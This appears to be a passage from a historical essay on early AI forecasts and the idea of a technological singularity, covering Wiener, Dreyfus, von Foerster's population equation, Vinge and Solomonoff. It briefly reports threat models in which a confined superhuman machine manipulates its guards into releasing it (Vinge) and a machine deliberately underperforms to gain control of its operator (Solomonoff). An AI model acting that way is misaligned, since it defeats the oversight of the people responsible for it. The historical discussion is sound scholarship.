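Chess turned out to be much harder than checkers, partly because a player has more legal moves to choose from. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, took 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). With those averages, a program that looks six moves ahead has to consider 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two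 moves further ahead in chess. Programmers therefore needed rules of thumb, which they called heuristics, for ignoring most moves without ignoring the good ones.

Researchers working on machine translation had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the field. But programs still couldn't reliably use context to choose among a word's possible meanings. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, thought the rapid early progress was misleading because researchers had solved many problems, but only the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. In 1966 an official committee found no prospect of machines translating general scientific text, and the US government canceled its funding for such projects.

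Perception programs had a similar weakness. Some could learn to recognize hand-printed letters of different sizes, but a person usually had to tell them which features to look for. In 1957 one researcher promised that in about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. Six years later Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewriting.

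Common sense was perhaps the hardest of all, because people barely notice they are using it. In 1970 Minsky and Papert were trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. If Darrach quoted him correctly, Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that "when Mary had a little lamb she didn't have it for lunch".

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had identified much of the problem in 1961. A computer can in principle imitate any machine, possibly including the brain, but only if somebody can describe that machine exactly. Games and formal logic have exact written rules, but nobody could write down the rules for recognizing a face or understanding a sentence. Success at checkers therefore gave little indication of how long those tasks would take. Shannon thought that machines for such tasks might need a different design, in which large groups of components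 worked together and no single component had an easily described function. Two years later he wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was more interested in controlling machines than in forecasting dates. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* on May 6, he rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His main example was a checkers program that could learn and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

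Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But machines work much faster than people, so the understanding might come too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He also worried about machines that did exactly what they were told. The owner of a bottle factory programmed to maximize production may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsalable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

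This danger does not depend on superhuman intelligence or on machines designing other machines. Wiener thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better, though that level might keep rising. He declined to predict when a machine would play master-level chess, but passed on his friends' estimate of 10 to 25 years. A note in an annotated edition of Wiener's paper gives the actual time as about 23 years, which makes his friends' estimate much more accurate than Simon and Newell's.

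Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* (Today in Science History) reproduces its central passage, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Barring malfunctions, he argued, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

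Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, but Wiener's examples don't require one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions are also much of what worried Wiener, because a programmer can specify rules without being able to foresee all their consequences. Samuel's program had shown this by beating him. He could have answered Wiener's point about speed more directly by arguing that programmers would notice bad results and correct them in time.

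Wiener and Samuel did not persuade each other. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener told an interviewer that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. Around 1981, long after Wiener's death, Samuel was still writing in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

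### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. Gelernter, for example, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

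Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress toward flying to the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he cannot climb past the treetop. Early success is evidence of steady progress only if the same method can reach the goal, and Dreyfus thought the methods of 1965 could not.

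Dreyfus based his argument on how people think. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. He attributed this to "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of the whole board that directs attention to the interesting part of it. People can also tell what is essential to a problem, and can leave a word or a situation partly ambiguous until they need to settle it. He argued that digital computers had none of these abilities. They could do well at simple formal tasks such as tic-tac-toe, logic and checkers, but would make only limited progress at complex ones such as chess, and none at everyday activities such as understanding language. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that believing otherwise "borders on self-delusion".

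Chess was Dreyfus's most vivid example. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Soon afterward, Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a computing newsletter printed the game with his remark underneath, he protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but he had also written that significant progress on this kind of task would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary computer.

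Papert used the match to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed. If it was not significant because it still played below world-champion level, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluded. Papert also denied that a machine has to play chess the way a person seems to. Samuel's program won at checkers even though it was not designed to imitate human thinking.

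His other replies dealt with the evidence of stagnation. Dreyfus relied mostly on early, well-known papers, and Papert thought that an outsider could easily mistake a field's move to specialized technical problems for a lack of progress. Dreyfus had also judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This was a strong point, since according to Muehlhauser, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, one of the main computers of the late 1950s.

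Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding his program's failures, but Papert again had the stronger argument. The 1962 article that Dreyfus called misleading was about people following a set of rules to find chess combinations, and it did not announce a chess-playing machine. Four months later, in a paper that Dreyfus himself quoted, Simon and his colleagues described the existing chess programs as mediocre.

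In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the deadline that Simon and Newell had set. It relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, the "counting out" that Dreyfus had thought inadequate for chess. Dreyfus was wrong about what it takes to win, though he may have been right about how people play. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) uses his chess remark as an example of how badly many philosophical arguments against AI aged.

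Muehlhauser is much more favorable. He read the paper expecting to dislike it and concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. That reading fits some passages, but elsewhere Dreyfus wrote that machines able to cope with everyday life would have to be "non-digital automata". This stronger claim was wrong, since digital computers running trained neural networks now translate languages and recognize images well. In 2007, before most of this progress, Dreyfus said that he had won and that his opponents had given up. His point about first steps remains sound, but it concerns when human-level AI would arrive, while Good's argument is about what would happen afterward.

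### Michie's poll, the Lighthill report and the loss of funding

Simon and Minsky were prominent, but they did not speak for everyone in the field. The earliest known survey is from 1972. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computing systems would have intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

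| Time until adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Only about a quarter of the experts Michie polled expected human-level AI by 1992. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, well after Simon's twenty years, though most still expected it within fifty years. The poll was small, and Michie does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were. He also asked only about human-level intelligence, so the answers don't show how many expected an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005.

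In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, which funded academic science in Britain. He judged that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same rapid growth in possibilities that had made chess so much harder than checkers. Researchers had known about this since the 1950s and used heuristics to deal with it. Lighthill thought that heuristics worked only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject, so he saw no route from them to general intelligence. The BBC broadcast a debate at the Royal Institution in which he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against him. McCarthy's main reply was that AI was a science in its own right, which studied how intelligence works in both brains and machines.

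The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US Defense Department's research agency reduced its AI funding at about the same time. Funding for neural networks, the approach Good had favored, had already mostly disappeared after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple versions had severe limits. Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for the field. Nils Nilsson, one of the builders of Shakey, considered 1975 the beginning of a boom, because the promise of practical applications kept total funding up.

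Researchers still nearly stopped making public forecasts of human-level AI, and most stopped talking about anything beyond it. The funding cuts probably made them more careful, but can't fully explain the change, because most of the forecasts did not return when the money did. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of these, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

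During this boom, some senior researchers warned their colleagues not to promise too much. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled that when money had been hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of disappointment. At a 1984 panel, the AI researcher Drew McDermott urged the field to discipline itself to avoid an "AI Winter", a term coined there for a collapse in support. Human-level AI seems to have become an embarrassing subject more because the early forecasts failed than because money was lacking.

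A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser analyzed contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two, and the AI researcher David Waltz made the other. Both men based their dates on when they expected computers to match the brain's computing power, rather than on what AI programs could do at the time.

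## How the word singularity came from mathematics and physics

Most AI researchers avoided talking about machines beyond the human level, but in 1982 Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, began to discuss the subject under a new name, the "technological singularity". Mathematicians and physicists already used "singularity" for several things, and other writers had applied the word to human history at least twice before him.

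### Poles, essential singularities and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The simplest important case is a pole, where the function becomes infinite. The function 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. Hyperbolic growth has this kind of singularity at its critical date. Poles are fairly mild singularities, because the function grows in a known way near them and the formula works again on the other side. The answers there may make no sense, however. For example, a population that followed a simple hyperbola would become negative after the critical date.

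An essential singularity is much wilder. The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, which mathematicians picture as points on a plane. The usual example is e^(1/z) near z = 0, where the result depends on the direction of approach:

- If z is a small positive number, the function is enormous. It is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 3 × 10^43 at z = 0.01.
- If z is a small negative number, the function is nearly zero.
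- If z approaches along the imaginary axis, the function always has size 1, but it runs around a circle faster and faster and never settles.

The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any disk around an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every complex value infinitely many times, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z), the exception is zero. The function equals 5, for example, at a point about 0.15 from the singularity, at another about 0.0016 away, and at infinitely many points closer still. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a function's value from how close we are to an essential singularity, whereas we know that the function is very large near a pole.

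In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. For the simplest kind of black hole, the equations make this curvature infinite at the center, which is called a gravitational singularity. Most physicists doubt that infinite curvature exists in nature. They conclude that general relativity fails at the singularity and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will replace it.

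The event horizon of a black hole is separate from the singularity. It is the surface from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape, and for a black hole with the mass of the Sun its radius is about three kilometers. The horizon hides the interior from everyone outside, but general relativity still works there. The stretching forces at the horizon are weaker for bigger black holes, a hundred times weaker for ten times the mass, so a traveler could cross the horizon of a very large one without noticing. Physicists could calculate what would happen to the traveler next, until very near the center. They had once confused the horizon with a singularity because a term in the original 1916 solution becomes infinite at both places. At the horizon, the infinity comes only from the choice of coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole even though the surface there is normal.

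People often picture the technological singularity as a point in the future that nobody can see past. This resembles a black hole's event horizon more than its singularity, because the horizon is what blocks the view. Outsiders cannot see past the horizon, but a traveler who crosses it can still see their surroundings. Similarly, people living after the arrival of superhuman machines would presumably be able to see something of their own world.

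### Ulam's obituary of von Neumann

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a long obituary of John von Neumann, his friend of 25 years, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. A now-famous sentence in the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, describes a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

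Ulam did not say whose phrase it was, though later writers usually credit it to von Neumann. He put no quotation marks around the sentence, although he had quoted von Neumann directly in the one before, and he did not date the conversation. In the next paragraph, Ulam recalled that von Neumann liked to comment on historical and social events "with a mathematician's formulation", which describes the phrase well and suggests it could be his. But Ulam could evidently come up with such a metaphor himself, since a few lines later he wrote, in his own voice, that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". This is also a term from complex analysis, and it means extending a function beyond the region where its original formula works.

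Probably neither man meant "essential" strictly. Picard's theorem is about functions on the plane of complex numbers, and history runs along a single line of time, so the theorem does not apply to it. They may have meant only that the break would be real and that a better description would not remove it.

The passage does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam discussed computers and the theory of automata three pages later, as part of von Neumann's scientific work, and did not connect them with the conversation. Von Neumann had speculated in 1949 about automata that build more complex automata, so he could have had them in mind. But his 1955 *Fortune* article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, suggests a different worry. In it he argued that technology was outgrowing the limited size of the earth, and his examples included nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate.

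Vinge read Ulam's sentence in much the same way, but made it more definite than it was. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said that von Neumann used the term himself and thought advanced technology would make the situation unknowable. Ulam's sentence is about whether human affairs could continue, not whether anyone could predict what came next.

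Von Neumann's authority is also a weak reason to believe the forecast. Ulam reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were amazingly correct. But after the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not.

### The population equation of 1960

*Doomsday*, a paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, appeared in *Science* on November 4, 1960. It used the word "singularity" in its ordinary mathematical sense, referring to "the interesting singularity supposed to occur" around 2027, where its population curve became infinite.

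They started from what they called productivity, the number of births minus deaths per person per year. If productivity is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that it falls as a population grows, because the members compete for food and space. The result is an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, so that productivity rises with the population N:

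productivity = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Multiplying this by N gives the growth of the whole population, and the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors estimated the three unknown numbers from their 24 historical figures. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 179 billion and k = 0.99. Since k is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. It missed the historical figures by about 7% on average.

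The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it fell on a Friday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke and pointed to the five-and-a-half-year margin of error.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with the same formula, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. The calculation assumes the formula is right, so the shrinking margins show only how precisely someone could have estimated the numbers in it. They don't account for the possibility that growth would stop following the formula, so they aren't growing evidence for the date.

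Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect growth to follow their equation to the end. They joked that people a few generations on would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and then proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) interprets the equation's real implication as being that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads the original paper as tongue-in-cheek.

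Many readers at the time could not tell whether the paper was serious. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes it as something of a sensation that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never admitted in print how serious he was. His archive shows that he and his students had first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death. MacEachern finds the published word, "squeezed", clearer and funnier. When *Science* sent von Foerster one of the replies, he took it seriously and wrote a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last minute that the reply was a joke and had to rewrite his answer.

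Other replies were serious. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, and that its authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. The underlying disagreement was about method. Demographers projected populations from birth and death rates, while von Foerster's side also considered people's ability to increase their resources by communicating. For a long time, events seemed to favor von Foerster. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of the main contributions, includes his own 1987 paper, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

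By then, population growth had already stopped following the curve. Authors date this change anywhere from the 1960s to 2000, partly because some look at population size and others at its growth rate. The table below compares figures from the 1960 formula with United Nations and World Bank estimates, all rounded.

| Year | Growth rate the formula required | Actual growth rate | Population by the formula | Actual population |
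|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 1975 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 0.9% | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

The formula required the growth rate to keep rising. According to Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the real rate peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper appeared. It fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. But the actual population had started about a tenth above the formula's figure and stayed above it until about 1993, so anyone checking only the total would not have seen for almost twenty years that the forecast had begun to fail.

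Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. That is about the cut that von Foerster and his students had asked for, but it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) shows the break by plotting 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the critical date. The real figures follow such a line fairly closely from about 1800 to 2000, then bend away from it. Yakovenko fits the bend with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, so growth would have to stop almost immediately, whereas the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would continue into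 the 2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits the past data well, but so did von Foerster's, and a good fit does not settle whether the forecast is right.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a hyperbola near its end. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a more general equation by assuming that population size has only a small effect on growth per person. As the critical date approaches, the effect is no longer small, so the approximation fails.

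The 1960 paper was not about machines. The blogger Scott Alexander connected it to them in an essay for the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019) that he labeled very speculative. He argued that more people had produced more ideas, which had made it possible to feed more people, until richer societies began to have fewer children. Machines that could do research might restore this loop, because a richer society could buy more of them.

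### Vinge's early uses

Vinge reached the subject through a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed his story *Bookworm, Run!*, about a chimpanzee whose mind scientists had linked to a computer. He then wanted to write about a human with the same enhancement. By Vinge's account, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

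Campbell's point was that a character cannot have a thought that the author is unable to have. Authors can partly get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by deciding how a mystery ends before they write the detective's deductions. These tricks let an author imitate someone who thinks very fast or knows a great deal, but they don't help with ideas the author could never understand.

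Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In the 2001 interview, he recalled that he had been considering what would follow if anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence. He thought things would soon be very different, and partly unknowable, because people would no longer supply the creative impulse.

Vinge put the idea in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The dictionary entry *Singularity* gives this as the earliest known use in print. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war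 in between to hold back progress.

The comparison confuses the center of a black hole, for which physicists lack a theory, with the horizon, which keeps outsiders from seeing in.

In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge found a way to write about the far future without a war. His characters have devices that enclose people in bubbles where no time passes. A small group who spent the critical period of the twenty-third century inside them come out to find everyone else gone. Those who went in latest have the most advanced equipment, so the survivors can see that technology was improving faster and faster shortly before the end. They argue about whether humanity turned into something greater or somebody destroyed it, and never find out. Vinge thus described the world before and after the singularity but left out the event itself, which Campbell's objection had made impossible to write.

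### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave his fullest account in the talk he wrote for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be intelligence greater than human, and he named four ways in which it might arise:

- Someone might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent.
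- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

Vinge saw the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. Several routes justify more confidence only to the extent that they can fail separately, and he noted that all but the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. If hardware had stopped improving, three of the four would have suffered together.

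Vinge thought that improving people, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and connecting electronics to nerves, where even 100 bits per second would be useful. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it was not. Humans have evolved to compete for their lives, so an enhanced human might be more dangerous than a machine designed from scratch.

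Vinge argued for a rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental experiments at far higher speeds might leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. The analogy makes a large change plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the change would be fast, because many ideas still need testing in the world. For example, a drug designer who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment.

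Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like a human mind but faster. A world of such minds would have what later writers call a speed explosion. He used this idea to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. If a confined machine thought a million times as fast as its guards, it could do two years of planning in about one minute of their time. Sooner or later, Vinge thought, it would offer some "helpful advice" that led to its release. He was equally skeptical of building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favor the unrestricted machines.

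"Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Even the best outcome troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or repeat itself, and if it grew enough, it might have little in common with the person it had been.

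Vinge's emphasis on minds set him apart from von Neumann, who he thought was "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He believed Good had captured the essence of the runaway but avoided its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

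In the essay's abstract, Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023, but in the main text he gave a window of 2005 to 2030. He chose fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the gap could be a factor of ten billion. Computers that doubled in power every 18 months would close the smaller gap in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50, but Vinge doubted that the trend could last 50 years. If the gap was the larger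 one, or if the philosophical arguments against thinking machines were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Progress would end, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

That forecast was easier to check than most in this literature, but it covered only one way the prediction of a singularity could be wrong. Hardware might also keep improving without anyone finding out how to write the software. Vinge discussed this possibility in February 2007 in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome apart from a catastrophe, but he now proposed two signs that it was not going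 to happen. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, however much money people spent on them, and demand for better hardware would weaken because nobody could make use of it.

He then sketched three futures without a singularity. In one, nuclear rivalry returned and ended in a war. In another, population leveled off and the world slowly became richer and more peaceful. In the third, civilizations repeatedly collapsed and recovered. He considered war the greatest danger and argued for self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. The 1993 essay had presented the singularity as practically unavoidable if it was possible at all. The talk was a useful correction, because a war could prevent a singularity that was technically possible.

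### How well the metaphor fits

The comparison with physics does illustrate one useful idea, that a theory can work well over a wide range and fail completely outside it because it leaves something out. Most economic and technological forecasts assume that people do the inventing. If machines took over that work, past rates of progress might be a poor guide to later ones, even if the past rates had been measured correctly.

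We can't tell from a model's breakdown what will happen instead. Von Foerster's formula had to fail by 2026, and it failed about fifty years early, when population growth slowed. Vinge expected models of technological progress to fail in the opposite direction, with events moving faster than anyone had projected. The word "singularity" fits a slowdown just as well, so he needed his argument about superhuman minds to support that prediction.

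Vinge never intended the word to suggest an infinity, and the "exponential runaway" in his 1993 essay would not produce one. He had no equation for calculating a date, but the word makes the range of dates he predicted sound like a precise, calculated point.

Black holes give less support than they seem to for the claim that the future becomes unknowable. An event horizon stops signals, but we never receive signals from the future anyway and know about next year only by inference. Physicists also make inferences about the inside of a black hole, and they can predict its pull on nearby stars very accurately without knowing what happens at the center. To show that inference fails after superhuman minds arrive, Vinge had to rely on Campbell's point that we cannot think their thoughts. This limits detailed predictions but does not rule out broader ones, just as a weak chess player can easily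 predict who will win a champion's game without being able to predict the champion's moves.

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", yet he also discussed what minds beyond the wall would be like, how they would communicate and how they might treat people. He thought that studying strong superhumanity would give the best guesses about that world, which would be pointless if the wall were completely opaque.

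Other writers soon used the word without Vinge's emphasis on minds. The dictionary entry *Singularity* quotes a 1989 story in *Analog* by Marc Stiegler, in which a character credits the idea to Vinge but describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. That is closer to the conversation in Ulam's obituary than to Vinge's definition. By 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* was using "the Singularity" for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as human intelligence, without any claim about unpredictability.

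## Solomonoff's 1985 equations and the infinity point

Vinge described runaway progress but gave no equation for it. Ray Solomonoff published one in June 1985, about two and a half years after Vinge's *Omni* column, in a five-page article in *Human Systems Management*. He listed the steps he expected between the AI of his day and machines far more capable than all computer scientists together. He then calculated how quickly the last steps would happen if machines did much of the research.

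### Solomonoff's background

Solomonoff was born in Cleveland in 1926, studied physics at the University of Chicago, and was one of about ten people at the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. His best-known work is algorithmic probability, which he published in 1960 as a general way to predict how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every program that would make a universal computer print the sequence so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length. The probability of a continuation is then its share of the total weight. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, point out that no computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the method serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. They also remark that it was unusual for a productive scientist to have no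 regular job. From 1970 he worked mostly through his one-man company, Oxbridge Research.

His wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that in his junior year of college he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. Her earlier biography, *Events Foreseen; Ray Solmonoff and his Theory of Probabilistic Prediction* (2020), mentions a failed attempt around 1950 to gather scientists interested in thinking machines, but does not mention dangers.

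Firmer evidence of his concern comes from a 1967 paper, quoted in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (Dowe, 2013). Solomonoff wrote there that he wanted many intelligent people to think about the problems of AI before they arose. He felt that the realization of AI would be "a sudden occurrence". A section called "The Problem of the Ambitious Subordinate" dealt with a machine that might deliberately perform badly to gain control over its operator.

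### Seven milestones

In the 1985 paper, Solomonoff divided the development of AI into seven milestones and estimated the time between them.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the invention of new concepts | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
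| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 more years, from his equations |

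If we read "a few years" as three and add up the estimates, G falls between 2015 and 2069. Using the range Solomonoff thought more likely for B narrows this to between 2016 and 2044. Most of the spread comes from B, which he called the most critical bottleneck.

He thought B was the bottleneck partly because so few people were working on it. Expert systems were making money and had drawn many bright graduate students away from general theory. He considered some work promising, including Minsky's account of the mind as a large number of small problem solvers and his own research on training a machine on a sequence of gradually harder problems. Another was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had done well in several areas. But Lenat had not been able to get Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself, so milestone C was also some way off.

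Solomonoff considered whether engineers might reach something like E without a general theory. Japan's "fifth generation" project was trying to do this by putting many expert systems into one very fast computer. But an expert system imitates the conscious part of human thought, and he suspected that many of people's more interesting activities are unconscious. If the unconscious mind works differently, adding more expert systems would have serious limits. For similar reasons, he doubted that programmers could write down all the ways in which context changes the meaning of a word, and thought a machine would have to learn them, as people do.

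### Deriving the infinity point

For the last two milestones, Solomonoff used a pair of equations with three quantities:

- c is the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. The human community alone has size 1, so c = 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on machines that do research. R = 1 would buy machines equal to the entire human community in one year, at the starting prices.

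The first equation describes how money adds researchers:

dc/dt = R × x

The second describes how researchers make computers cheaper:

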